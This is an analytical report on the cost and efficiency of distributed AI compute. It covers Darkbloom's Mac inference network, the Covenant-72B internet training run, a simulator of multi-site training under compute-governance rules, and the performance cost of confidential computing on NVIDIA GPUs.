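Darkbloom sells inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. A coordinator run by its developer, Eigen Labs, sends each request to a suitable Mac, and the Mac's owner earns money. The network is small. Bankless' *Eigen Labs Is Turning Idle Macs Into a Private AI Network* reported a peak of about 250 active providers in May 2026.

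Darkbloom's *Cost-Efficient Private AI Inference on Verified Macs* advertises prices about 50% below those of typical providers, on the argument that owners have already paid for their Macs and the main remaining cost is electricity. In October, Darkbloom told its members to expect lower earnings. Tom's Hardware's *Firm that lets you rent out your idle Mac for AI inference* quotes Kydo, a researcher at Eigen Labs, as saying, "The market caught up to our price." Kydo, who is a competitor of the data centers, estimated that output per NVIDIA cluster had risen about 20-fold during the year and that data centers could cut prices by 90% and still make a profit.

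The advertised discount and the October warning may both be accurate, because the website compares Darkbloom's prices with other providers' list prices. Darkbloom's prices were also unusually low. During the trial phase, Mac owners kept all the revenue from inference and could earn a monthly bonus for staying online, so the prices did not have to cover the cost of running the network.

The effect on earnings is uncertain. The median operator among Darkbloom's top 50 earned about $160 a month. Tom's Hardware reports that token prices for Anthropic had fallen 77% since May, and calculates that the same percentage drop in earnings would leave that operator with about $37. But Darkbloom's Macs run open models, whose prices may have moved differently.

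Inference suits scattered machines far better than training does. Requests are independent, a single Mac can handle each one, and a machine that drops out delays only its own work. Darkbloom therefore avoided most of the losses from slow links, but it still struggled to undercut data centers. This weakens the idea that idle hardware will always be cheaper because its owner has already paid for it. It is weak evidence about the price ratio for training, though. GPU rents rose in 2026 while the price of inference fell, so the savings must have come largely from serving more requests per GPU. Some of the methods for doing that, such as processing many users' requests together, don't help a training run that already works in large batches.

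Darkbloom's privacy claims are closer to what a closed developer needs. The customer's software encrypts each request, and only a key held in the chosen Mac's secure hardware can decrypt it. Each Mac also provides attestation, and its operating system blocks debuggers and memory inspection. Darkbloom claims that this prevents a Mac's owner from reading requests through software, but the owner can still attack the hardware directly. A footnote in Darkbloom's *The compute grid powered by people* limits the privacy guarantees to direct requests. According to Tom's Hardware, Darkbloom's main client is OpenRouter, which passes on requests from its own customers, and much of the traffic may therefore lack these guarantees. The models listed on the site are openly available, so Darkbloom has not yet had to keep valuable weights secret from the Macs' owners.

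## Training over the open internet: Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B is a language model with 72.7 billion weights, trained over the internet by a changing group of independent participants. Its GPUs belonged to different hosts in different places, whereas Puro-2B's GPUs shared one fast network. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, call this the largest training run of its kind. The run processed about 1.1 trillion tokens and used roughly 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 28 times the compute of the Puro-2B run but about a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4.

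The developer, Covenant AI, coordinated the run through Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people in crypto-tokens for AI-related work. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval. Training began on 12 September 2025, and the results came out in March 2026.

### How separate machines trained one model

The training method, SparseLoCo, builds on DiLoCo, which requires little communication between participants. In DiLoCo, participants train separately for a while, average their changes, and resume from the same updated weights. Each shared update also includes momentum, a sum of earlier average changes in which older changes count less. Momentum keeps the model moving in directions that persist from one update to the next.

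SparseLoCo drops this shared momentum and compresses what the participants send. In the Covenant run, one round worked as follows:

1. Each participant's server started from the shared weights θ and took 30 training steps on its own data, arriving at new weights θ_r.
2. The server calculated the difference Δ_r = θ − θ_r, called a pseudo-gradient, which has one entry for every weight.
3. It added a leftover from earlier rounds, e_r, to get a_r = 0.95 × e_r + Δ_r.
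4. It divided a_r into blocks of 4,096 entries and kept only the 64 largest in each block, ignoring signs.
5. It rounded each of these to one of four values, which takes two bits, and uploaded the result, s_r.
6. It stored whatever it had not sent as the new leftover, e_r = a_r − s_r.
7. Every server downloaded the uploads selected for that round and calculated the same new weights, θ − α × (average of s_r), where α sets the size of the update.

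Step 6 is called error feedback, and without it small changes would never reach the other participants. An entry that changes by the same small amount every round can build up to 20 times that amount, which is often large enough to send. Some information is still lost because the factor of 0.95 makes old leftovers shrink each round.

Error feedback also provides much of the benefit of DiLoCo's momentum, according to *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025). Removing momentum from DiLoCo raised a small model's loss, or prediction error, from 2.76 to 2.87. SparseLoCo, which has no separate momentum, reached 2.70.

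Because anyone could take part, some uploads might contain useless or harmful changes. A validator, a participant who checks the others' work, tested samples of the uploads on small batches of text and chose at most 20 to average. The software also rescaled the uploads so that no single one could dominate the average.

### How much data each round moved

Each entry a server sent took 14 bits, 2 for its value and 12 for its position in the block. One upload was therefore 72.7 billion × 64/4,096 × 14 bits, or about 2 gigabytes. The table compares this with sending the whole difference at 110 megabits per second, the upload limit that Lidin and colleagues give.

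| Format | Size of one upload | Time at 110 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| All entries, 32 bits each | 291 GB | 5.9 hours |
| All entries, 16 bits each | 145 GB | 2.9 hours |
| All entries, 8 bits each | 73 GB | 1.5 hours |
| SparseLoCo | 2.0 GB | 2.4 minutes |

The run's reported compression of more than 146-fold is relative to 32-bit numbers, and is 73-fold relative to 16-bit numbers. Exchanging data once every 30 steps instead of at every step reduces the amount sent by another factor of 30.

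Downloads shrink much less, because each server needs every other contributor's upload. With 20 contributors, each server downloads 19 files totalling about 38 gigabytes per round, and each additional contributor increases that total.

### Time lost to communication

Each round had 20 minutes of computing and, on average, 70 seconds of communication, so the servers spent 94.5% of the time computing. In INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect's earlier training run over the internet, the share was 82.1%, even though the model had only 10 billion weights. That run exchanged every entry at 8 bits, which took 8.3 minutes after every 38 minutes of computing.

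The 70 seconds don't fit the link speeds reported with them. Lidin and colleagues state that no node downloaded faster than 500 megabits per second or uploaded faster than 110. At those speeds, the upload would take 2.4 minutes and the downloads another 10, and the share of time spent computing would fall to about 62%. Downloading 38 gigabytes in 70 seconds would require about 4.3 gigabits per second. Sarfi and colleagues describe the 70 seconds as a measurement from a test on a 70-billion-weight model, and that test may have used different settings.

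The 94.5% figure is plausible, since *Checkpoint-One*, Covenant AI's progress report from early in the run, gives a communication overhead of 6%. But the participants probably had much faster connections than the stated limits. A developer who wants the cheapest machines might not get such speeds, since Sarfi and colleagues call 300 megabits per second common for machines rented on Vast.ai. At that speed and with the same settings, servers would compute only about 53% of the time, unless the developer lengthened the rounds or overlapped the downloads with training.

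Although the servers spent most of their time computing, their GPUs ran well below peak speed. Each server processed about 11.8 million tokens in its 20 minutes of computing. For eight B200s with a peak of about 2,250 TFLOP/s each, that is roughly 24% utilization, compared with 35% in the earlier cost example. Slow software may explain this gap better than the distance between servers does, because the gap arises while the servers are working separately.

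The run seems to have lost more time than this. At 21 minutes each, its 6,190 rounds would take 91 days, but it may have taken almost five months. Pre-training had finished by early February, according to The Tao Daily's *Templar (SN3) Completes Pre-Training of Covenant72B*. Covenant AI reported that validator crashes knocked participants out of sync, but it has not published the total time lost.

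### Learning lost to infrequent updates

When servers train separately, their copies of the model diverge, and averaging their changes improves the model less than the same number of closely coordinated steps would. Measuring this shortfall requires training the same model on the same data in one cluster. Sarfi and colleagues considered that impractical at 72 billion weights, so the best evidence comes from their smaller models.

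With 512 million weights, ordinary training reached a loss of 2.69. SparseLoCo's best results on the same number of tokens were:

| Steps between exchanges | 8 participants | 16 participants | 32 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2.70 | 2.74 | 2.77 |
| 50 | 2.78 | 2.80 | 2.88 |
| 100 | 2.82 | 2.88 | 3.02 |

Longer gaps between exchanges and more participants both make the result worse, so runs across hundreds of sites may do worse still. These results also use the best compression setting for each case. At the Covenant run's setting, which sends 1.6% of the entries, 16 participants reached 2.76 with 15 steps between exchanges and 2.92 with 50.

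The penalty was smaller for a larger model. With 2 billion weights, 16 participants and 50 steps, SparseLoCo reached a loss of 2.36, against 2.34 for ordinary training. In the same experiments, going from 512 million to 2 billion weights took about 15 times as much computing and lowered the ordinary loss by 0.35. At that rate, closing the 0.02 gap would take about 17% more computing, so the learning part of e_sync would be about 0.86. Multiplying by the 94.5% computing share gives an e_sync of about 0.81, close to the 0.80 assumed for modest losses in the first illustration. This rough estimate is sensitive to rounding in the reported losses, and nobody has tested it at 72 billion weights.

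The finished model's benchmark scores are at least consistent with a small penalty for training over the internet. Lidin and colleagues compared it with two models trained in ordinary clusters, K2 from the LLM360 project and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| | Covenant-72B | K2 (65B) | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
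| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| Average | 69.6 | 69.3 | 71.3 |

Covenant-72B matches K2 on average with somewhat less training, but the three models learned from different data, which affects their scores. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 62.5 before a short final phase on higher-quality text and 67.1 after it. Without that phase, it would have scored below both cluster-trained models. LLaMA-2 is also a weak baseline because it dates from 2023, and Clark, in *ImportAI 449*, calls Covenant-72B itself "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

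Changing participation also caused problems. Too few participants joined to reach the token target on schedule, so the team held the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, constant for 13,500 steps. Later, progress stalled until the team reduced α from 1 to 0.65.

### What the computing would have cost

Covenant AI told participants that they needed at least eight B200 data-center GPUs, or the equivalent, to be competitive. Eight B200s would cost about $30 an hour at CCIR's April marketplace price. This requirement contradicts The Tao Daily's *The Bittensor Schism*, which describes the participants as using commodity GPUs and ordinary home internet connections.

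Lidin and colleagues give no total cost for Covenant-72B. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey by Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), finds that decentralized training projects rarely report what they spent on computing and communication, and that Covenant-72B's efficiency relative to a single data center "remains unspecified".

The published figures allow a rough estimate. On average, 24.4 participants were active in each round, but only 16.9 had their updates included. At least 70 took part over the whole run. The estimate below assumes that each participant used eight B200s and each round took 21 minutes. For the cluster, it assumes 35% utilization and about $6.60 per GPU-hour, the dedicated price implied by CCIR's April data.

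| Case | B200 GPU-hours | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Internet run, participants whose updates counted | 295,000 | $1.1 million |
| Internet run, all active participants | 426,000 | $1.6 million |
| Same FLOP in a dedicated cluster | 169,000 | $1.1 million |

So at market prices, the actual run was probably no cheaper than a cluster, and it was about 40% more expensive if the rejected work is included. Some participants may have owned their machines and paid less. The estimate also leaves out storage, the validators and any stoppages between rounds.

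But if the run had been better organized, with the remote servers also reaching 35% utilization and every update counting, the computing would have cost about $0.7 million, or $0.8 million after allowing for the lost learning. That would be around 30% less than the cluster, before the cost of any protection.

### Who paid the participants

Participants earned newly issued crypto-tokens through Bittensor, which consists of 128 subnets, each with its own task and token. Covenant AI then gave the model away under an open licence, so no customer paid for the training. Instead, the people who bought or held the tokens bore the cost.

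The network as a whole pays out far more in these rewards than it earns. In *State of Bittensor*, Gaspar estimates the rewards at hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of tokens a year, against annualized revenue of about $17 million, and reports criticism that the network heavily subsidizes its subnets. This admission is notable because Gaspar has a financial interest in Bittensor. BlockEden.xyz (2026) puts the rewards at about $360 million a year.

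The Covenant participants' earnings in dollars are not public, and the best clue to them is in The Tao Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?*. During the run, the subnet destroyed half of the tokens meant for participants and paid out the rest. Afterwards it held a programming contest whose winner received about 5% of the tokens meant for participants, worth roughly $5,000 a day. At the same token price, the half paid out during the run would have been worth about $50,000 a day, almost three times the $17,700 needed to rent servers for all 24.4 active participants. The participants probably earned less than this, because news of the run had pushed up the token's price by the time of the contest.

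A closed developer could not count on such a subsidy. In April 2026 Covenant AI left Bittensor, and its founder, Sam Dare, accused the network's co-founder Jacob Steeves of suspending Covenant's token rewards. Steeves denied having that power, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*. Bittensor's main token fell by at least 15% within hours. A developer that paid its hosts in tokens would risk losing those hosts whenever the token's price fell.

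Token rewards may also distort the rental prices used earlier. Lium, whose H100s at $1.79 gave a price ratio of 0.55, is a Bittensor subnet. The Tao Daily's *Sam Discusses Covenant's Decentralized AI Stack on Hash Rate Pod* says many of the network's computing subnets overpay hosts and underprice their machines to attract users. If this applies to Lium, the bottom of the range for p_d / p_c partly reflects a subsidy from token buyers, and the next-lowest November ratio for the H100, 0.67, is safer to use.

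### What every participant could read

Every participant had a complete copy of the current weights, spread across the eight GPUs of their server. They also had the training code and settings, and they downloaded the training text in advance. Each participant uploaded their updates to online storage and posted the location and read key on the blockchain, so anyone with one saved copy of the model could keep it up to date by applying each round's updates, without doing any training. Compressing the updates made them smaller but did not prevent this.

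Covenant AI planned to publish the weights anyway, but a closed developer would have to run every server inside a TEE and check its attestation. The data, updates and saved models would have to stay encrypted outside the TEEs. The validator would need the same protection because it also holds the full model. The B200 supports this protection, but any resulting slowdown would add to the losses above.

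Attestation would also change how the participants compete. In the Covenant run, they could earn more by rewriting the training code to run faster, and Covenant AI shortened the computing window when it noticed these speedups. The developer of a closed model would have to approve each version of the code before that version could pass attestation, but it could then trust that each host had done the assigned work. In an average round of the Covenant run, roughly 30% of active participants had their updates go unused, and a closed developer might avoid paying for much of that group.

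## Modelled cost of a 10^25 FLOP run spread over many sites

A training run of 10^25 FLOP would be about 20 times as large as Covenant-72B's, so its cost over the internet has to be modelled. Above that size, the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to carry out safety evaluations. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) built a simulator to test whether a developer could evade such rules by spreading its chips over many small sites. Rahman, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, is mainly concerned with enforcement, but the simulator also estimates the cost of distributed training.

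Rahman's conditions are harsh because the scenario involves evading a proposed treaty, which would require owners to register any cluster faster than 16 H100s. Every site therefore stays at or below that speed. Each has an ordinary internet connection, with 100 megabits per second (Mbps) as the standard case, and the run may last up to 740 days. The simulator searches for the cheapest hardware that can finish the job under these conditions. A developer that rents machines openly could use larger sites and faster links.

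### The efficiency formula

The simulator converts the computing that the chips perform into the amount that a single cluster would need for the same result:

single-cluster equivalent = computing performed × η

η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

Each factor lies between 0 and 1:

- η_H is for the update interval, the H training steps that sites take between exchanges. Rahman sets this factor to 1 − α × log10(H), where α is smaller for larger models. At 250 billion weights α is about 0.05, so an interval of 50 steps costs roughly 9% of the computing.
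- η_comp is for errors introduced by compressing the updates. Rahman sets it to 0.99 for 150-fold compression, based on Covenant-72B.
- η_rep is for divergence between replicas, the separately trained copies of the model. The loss grows with the number of replicas and shrinks with the size of the model. In most of Rahman's runs this is the largest loss, with values from 0.15 to 0.90.
- η_act applies only when several sites share one replica, each holding some of its layers. They then have to send the layers' intermediate results, called activations, over the internet. This factor covers the errors from compressing them and the time that sites spend waiting for each other.

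A separate factor, χ, corrects for training a model that is too small for its computing budget. The best balance for any budget is usually put at about 20 tokens of training text per weight. A small site lacks the memory for a large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one on more text than is ideal. Multiplying the computing used by χ gives the amount that a model of the ideal size would have needed to reach the same quality.

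### Hardware cost at different link speeds

The table lists the cheapest simulated hardware for 10^25 FLOP of single-cluster equivalent computing, before applying χ. The GH200 is an NVIDIA chip with the H100's speed but more memory, and the A100 is an older chip.

| Link speed per site | Sites and chips | Weights | H | η | χ | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 Mbps | 16 sites of 16 H100s | 91 billion | 2 | 0.82 | 0.54 | $12.9 million |
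| 300 Mbps | 23 sites of 16 H100s | 91 billion | 7 | 0.54 | 0.45 | $18.6 million |
| 100 Mbps | 34 sites of 16 GH200s | 160 billion | 19 | 0.37 | 0.63 | $30.7 million |
| 30 Mbps | 168 sites of 50 A100s | 250 billion | 61 | 0.15 | 0.62 | $118.6 million |
| 10 Mbps | 3,082 sites of 16 GH200s | 310 billion | 4 | 0.42 | 0.95 | $2.79 billion |

Slower links raise the cost in two ways that reinforce each other. Sites have to train longer between exchanges, which wastes some of their work, and the developer then needs more sites to make up for it, which increases the divergence between replicas. At 100 Mbps, η_H is about 0.94 and η_comp is 0.99, so η_rep must be about 0.40 to give the total of 0.37. Nearly all the loss at that speed comes from this divergence.

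At 10 Mbps the links are too slow to keep the chips busy. In the cheapest arrangement, pairs of sites share each replica, and the chips do only about 1% of the arithmetic they could do in the time. The η of 0.42 in that row covers only the arithmetic they actually do.

Few developers would have to accept such speeds. Rahman cites average upload speeds of 57 Mbps in the United States and 47 Mbps in China, and notes that a faster connection costs almost nothing compared with a site's hardware, which is worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. Home computers are the exception, because the host's connection may be the only one available.

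### Three times the cost of a cluster, or more than four

Rahman estimates that distributed training at 100 Mbps costs about three times as much as centralized training. The published figures are consistent with chips running at 40% utilization for the full 740 days, using 8-bit arithmetic. Under the same assumptions, a single cluster would need about 197 H100s and cost about $10 million, so the 34 sites cost 3.1 times as much. Part of the difference is that a GH200 costs 12% more than an H100 of the same speed. With identical chips, the multiple is 1/0.37, or 2.7.

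These multiples leave out χ, the penalty for training a model smaller than the ideal size. Each of the 34 sites has room for only 160 billion weights, while the ideal for this much compute is about 420 billion. The run would train the smaller model on about 29 trillion tokens, seven times the ideal amount. With the penalty included, only 0.37 × 0.625 = 0.23 of the compute is useful, and the multiple rises to about 4.3.

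The right multiple depends on the model the developer wants. Smaller models are cheaper to run for customers, so developers often train them on more text than the ideal amount, and Rahman thinks χ penalizes a modest excess too heavily. A developer that wanted 160 billion weights anyway would accept part of this loss in its own cluster too. The better figure is 4.3 for a developer that wants the best model its training budget can buy.

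Adding small sites does little to improve the model. Going from 34 sites to 101 triples the hardware cost to $91.3 million but raises quality-adjusted compute only from 6.4 to 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Small sites also become less competitive as the run grows. In the simulator, a 10^26 FLOP run needs 4,706 of them, costing $3.8 billion. That is about 38 times the cost of a single cluster on the same assumptions, even before applying χ.

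### Epoch AI's estimate and the experiments behind both

Epoch AI uses a simpler rule. It estimates that eight groups of machines need 1.5 times the computing of one, and assumes that each further eightfold increase multiplies the computing by 1.5 again. By this rule, which Epoch AI calls a naive extrapolation, 10,000 groups need six times the computing of one. For 34 sites the multiple is 2.0, compared with Rahman's 2.7 on identical chips.

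Both estimates rely on experiments in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion weights with the low-communication method DiLoCo, using one to eight replicas that usually exchanged updates every 30 steps. With eight replicas, the final loss was 3.9% higher than with ordinary training for the 35-million-weight model, but only 1.1% higher for the 2.4-billion-weight model. Based on how quickly loss falls as ordinary runs grow, closing those gaps would take about 2 times the computing for the smaller model and 1.25 times for the larger. The researchers also tested DiLoCo at 10 billion weights, but only with up to four replicas, and the gap was 0.3%.

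Epoch AI's rule extends results for eight replicas to 1,250 times as many, and does not account for the penalty being smaller in larger models. Rahman does account for this, but based the main factors on experiments with models of at most 16 billion weights and 16 replicas. The 100 Mbps case assumes a model ten times as large as the largest tested and about twice as many replicas. The 10 Mbps case has about 1,500 replicas, nearly 100 times as many as in the experiments.

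Newer measurements go up to 128 replicas. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, compared DiLoCo with their own method, IsoLoCo. IsoLoCo splits the averaged change to each weight matrix into separate directions and gives them all the same strength, so that a few strong ones cannot dominate. Their losses for a model with 512 million weights convert into approximate computing multiples:

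| Replicas | Epoch AI's rule | DiLoCo, relative to ordinary training | IsoLoCo, relative to IsoLoCo with one replica |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 32 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 64 | 2.3 | 7.1 | 3.1 |

Epoch AI's rule fits DiLoCo at eight replicas but is far too optimistic at 64. The model trained with 64 replicas was barely better than a normally trained model about a third of its size that used an eighth of the compute. IsoLoCo does much better. Its multiples would be even lower compared with ordinary training, but comparing it with a single IsoLoCo replica is fairer because a developer could also use IsoLoCo in a single cluster.

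Larger models seem to tolerate more replicas. *MuLoCo* (Thérien, Huang and colleagues, 2025) changed the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, for the training steps within each site. At 15 billion weights, training with 16 replicas nearly matched training with one. The multiple of 2.7 could therefore be too high, particularly if the developer uses these newer methods, but nobody has published a comparable test at 160 billion weights.

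The compression factor may err in the other direction. Covenant-72B has no uncompressed counterpart, so its results do not establish that 150-fold compression reduces efficiency by only 1%. In small-model tests by Sarfi and colleagues, Covenant's compression setting raised the loss by 0.02 over the best setting, equivalent to about 17% more computing by the earlier conversion. Horoi and colleagues did not test strong compression, which a site with a 100 Mbps link would need.

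### Break-even prices before protection

Rahman assumes the same chip prices for scattered sites and a single cluster, so the multiples on identical chips include no discount for cheap suppliers. Dividing 1 by a multiple gives the fraction of the cluster's chip price at which distributed training breaks even, if interruptions are no worse than in the cluster and neither setup has security costs.

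| Estimate | Computing multiple | Break-even price ratio | Break-even with χ included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman, 1,000 Mbps, 16 sites | 1.2 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Rahman, 300 Mbps, 23 sites | 1.9 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Rahman, 100 Mbps, 34 sites | 2.7 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Rahman, 30 Mbps, 168 sites | 6.7 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Rahman, 10 Mbps, 3,082 sites | about 250 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Epoch AI, 8 groups | 1.5 | 0.67 | – |
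| Epoch AI, 10,000 groups | 6 | 0.17 | – |

Rahman's published multiple of three would put the break-even ratio at 0.33. At the central market price ratio of about 0.7, only the 1,000 Mbps run is cheaper than a cluster, and not once χ is included. At 100 Mbps, even the ratio of 0.40 for small numbers of interruptible H100s would be too high to break even. With χ included and a price ratio of 0.7, the 100 Mbps run would cost three times as much as the cluster, so security would have to triple the cluster's cost for the two to cost the same.

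### Renting instead of buying

Rahman's totals cover the purchase of chips, servers and networking equipment, but leave out electricity, buildings and staff. Renting the hardware instead changes the totals much more than the ratios between them. The single cluster would use about 3.5 million GPU-hours, which would cost $8.4 million at April's one-year contract price of $2.40 an hour for an H100. The 34 sites would use 9.7 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $16 million if GH200s rented at the same price as H100s, with a 30% discount for remote machines.

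The length of the run matters more. A developer under competitive pressure would not spend two years on one model, because a rival could start later with better chips and methods and still finish first. Rahman calculates that current rates of progress limit a run to about 4.5 months. To finish in that time, a single cluster would need about 1,070 H100s, at little extra cost to a renter who pays by the hour. A developer using sites of 16 GPUs would need more than 250 sites, even if efficiency stayed at 0.26, the simulator's figure for 101 sites. The real number would be higher, because efficiency keeps falling as sites are added.

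### Larger sites and faster links

A developer with no need to hide could avoid much of this loss by using fewer, larger sites. Rahman also models a run the size of DeepSeek-v3's on seven sites, for which η is 0.60. If the same efficiency held at 10^25 FLOP, seven sites with about 255 GH200s each could finish in 4.5 months. Each site would have enough memory for a model of the ideal size, so the χ penalty would disappear. The computing multiple would be about 1.7 instead of 4.3, and the break-even price ratio would be 0.60.

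Such sites need faster links because they finish their training steps sooner. A site with 16 times as many GPUs needs roughly 16 times the bandwidth to exchange updates at the same interval, or about 1.6 gigabits per second here, which is far beyond most home connections but modest for a data center. Other simulations, with less compression, give requirements of a similar order. Charles and colleagues calculate that a model with 405 billion weights, exchanging updates every 100 steps, would need 2 gigabits per second to keep its chips computing half the time. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) describes sending parts of the model while training continues. Its simulations reach nearly full use of the chips at 4 gigabits per second, compared with 1,000 for ordinary data parallelism.

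Measured results for a few large sites are better than Rahman's 0.60. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google, 2026) reports training models of 2, 5 and 9 billion weights on eight groups of chips that never wait for each other. The models matched ordinary training on benchmarks, with average text scores of 69.8 and 70.1 in one comparison at 5 billion weights. Benchmarks are too noisy to reveal a loss of a few percent in computing, and that run used about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1/300 of 10^25. Still, the results suggest that e_sync could be well above 0.60 with about eight sites.

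The same method could make interruptible machines more useful. In one test, Douillard and colleagues started with four groups and temporarily raised the number to as many as 16, simulating spare capacity that came and went each day. Training time fell by up to 38% with the same total computing, and the benchmark averages hardly changed. A developer could therefore add spot machines when they are cheap without stopping the others.

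However, larger sites narrow the choice of hosts. A block of 255 GPUs is more likely to come from a specialist cloud than from the cheapest marketplaces. At the central price ratio of 0.7, the seven-site run would still cost about 17% more than a single cluster if η were 0.60. It would be cheaper only if e_sync were above 0.7. The Google results make that plausible, but it would leave little room for a slowdown from protection.

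### How much computing the existing networks have

A run of 10^25 FLOP in 4.5 months needs about 8.5 × 10^17 useful operations per second. In December 2025, Epoch AI put the largest active internet training network, Covenant AI's Templar, at an effective 9 × 10^17 operations per second. That would be just enough for the run, though it is about 300 times less than the largest AI data centers. But the Covenant-72B run on that network averaged about 6 × 10^16 over its 91 days of training rounds, so Epoch AI's figure is probably closer to the network's capacity than to the useful work it delivered. At the lower rate, 10^25 FLOP would take about five years.

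Epoch AI finds that the largest decentralized training runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest runs overall. If both trends continued, the two would meet after about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen, since a decentralized network would have to attract a large share of the world's spare chips. The volunteer computing project Folding@home peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 operations per second, enough for about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin's mining equipment is worth about $30 billion, roughly the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data center. From these two cases, Epoch AI estimates that decentralized networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. It expects the largest AI companies to keep building data centers, because they can afford to and the chips do more useful work there.

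## The slowdown from confidential computing on NVIDIA GPUs

The costs calculated so far leave out the slowdown from protecting the weights. Published results for training on several GPUs imply a confidentiality efficiency, e_conf, between 0.01 and 0.90. The lowest values come from a 2025 study that emulated the encryption in custom software. On real hardware, training that updates all of a model's weights kept between 79% and 90% of its speed, but these tests covered only single servers.

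### Where protection costs time

A protected server combines two kinds of TEE. The developer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, and the processor encrypts that machine's memory using a feature such as Intel's TDX. The GPUs run in a separate protected mode. The weights and data are unencrypted inside a GPU and its attached memory, so arithmetic runs at almost full speed. The slowdown comes from moving data between chips.

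Copies between the processor and the GPU slow down the most. A GPU can normally read the processor's memory directly, but in protected mode it cannot. Instead, the processor encrypts the data and puts it in a shared staging area called a bounce buffer, and the GPU fetches and decrypts it. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured about 10 gigabytes per second (GB/s) on this path. Only one processor core at a time encrypts data for each GPU, and using 16 threads instead of one cut the speed of copies to the GPU to 5.4 GB/s. In another test, they measured 3.5 GB/s, compared with 51.6 GB/s without protection. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, report a similar drop on the B300, from 55.7 GB/s to between 4 and 11 GB/s.

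Protection also adds a fixed delay to each command that the processor sends to the GPU, because commands travel over an encrypted channel too. Asad and Grunseid found that issuing one command to a single B200 took 15.7 microseconds with protection and 3.5 without it, and about 31 when all eight GPUs were in protected mode. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording a fixed sequence of commands, called a CUDA graph, and replaying it with a single command. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per step, protection made each step 2.41 times as long when the processor sent the commands separately, but only 1.04 times as long with a graph.

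The third slowdown is on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs in a server. The B200 and other Blackwell chips encrypt the traffic on it. Asad and Grunseid put the loss of bandwidth at about 10% when GPUs combine their results, although the speeds they measured, 185 GB/s without encryption and 156 GB/s with it, imply 16%. Small messages slow down more, with the typical delay rising from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. Protection also disables a feature that lets the switch between the GPUs add up their results, because the switch cannot read encrypted data.

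The older H100 and H200 have an eight-GPU protected mode that leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted. Verma and Drean still found almost the same delay per exchange on the H200 as on the B300, and concluded that most of it comes from NVIDIA's firmware, not the encryption. Overall, they found that protection slows the H200 less, with commands taking 2.0 to 2.6 times as long, against 3.5 to 3.9 times on the B300. The switch between H200s can also still add up their numbers, because it is inside the protected area. The developer gets weaker protection in return, which matters if a host can tap the links.

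### The University of Southern California emulation

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, studied data parallelism. To combine their gradients, the GPUs pass pieces around a ring, first adding them up and then distributing the totals. With n GPUs, each one sends and receives 2 × (n − 1) times, encrypting what it sends and decrypting what it receives. Training software also splits the gradients into k groups, so that it can send some while it is still calculating others. Each GPU therefore has to carry out this many cryptographic operations per training step:

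operations = 4 × k × (n − 1)

On four GPUs, that is 60 operations for ResNet-50, a small image-recognition model with five groups of gradients. For GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model with about 1.5 billion weights, it is 1,704 operations because the software splits its gradients into 142 groups.

| Emulated setup | Slowdown | e_conf |
|---|---|---|
| 4 GPUs, average of all models | 8.68 times | 0.12 |
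| 4 GPUs, ResNet-50 | 3.29 times | 0.30 |
| 4 GPUs, GPT-2 XL | 41.6 times | 0.02 |
| 4 GPUs, GPT-2 XL, fewer and larger groups | 3.03 times | 0.33 |
| 2 GPUs, GPT-2 XL, fewer and larger groups | 1.62 times | 0.62 |
| 2 GPUs, GPT-2 XL, weights divided between GPUs | 1.21 times | 0.83 |
| 8 GPUs, GPT-2 XL | 81.8 times | 0.01 |

Lee and colleagues cut the slowdown from 41.6 times to about three times by changing one setting so that the software sent nine large groups of gradients instead of about 145 small ones. Each large group took longer to encrypt, but the total encryption time fell by 90%.

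NVIDIA had described how it would protect traffic between GPUs but had not released the drivers, so Lee and colleagues had to emulate the encryption by writing their own GPU programs to encrypt, decrypt and authenticate the gradients. Even NVIDIA's August 2025 driver release could protect only one Blackwell GPU at a time, and its eight-GPU mode for the H100 generation left the links between GPUs unencrypted.

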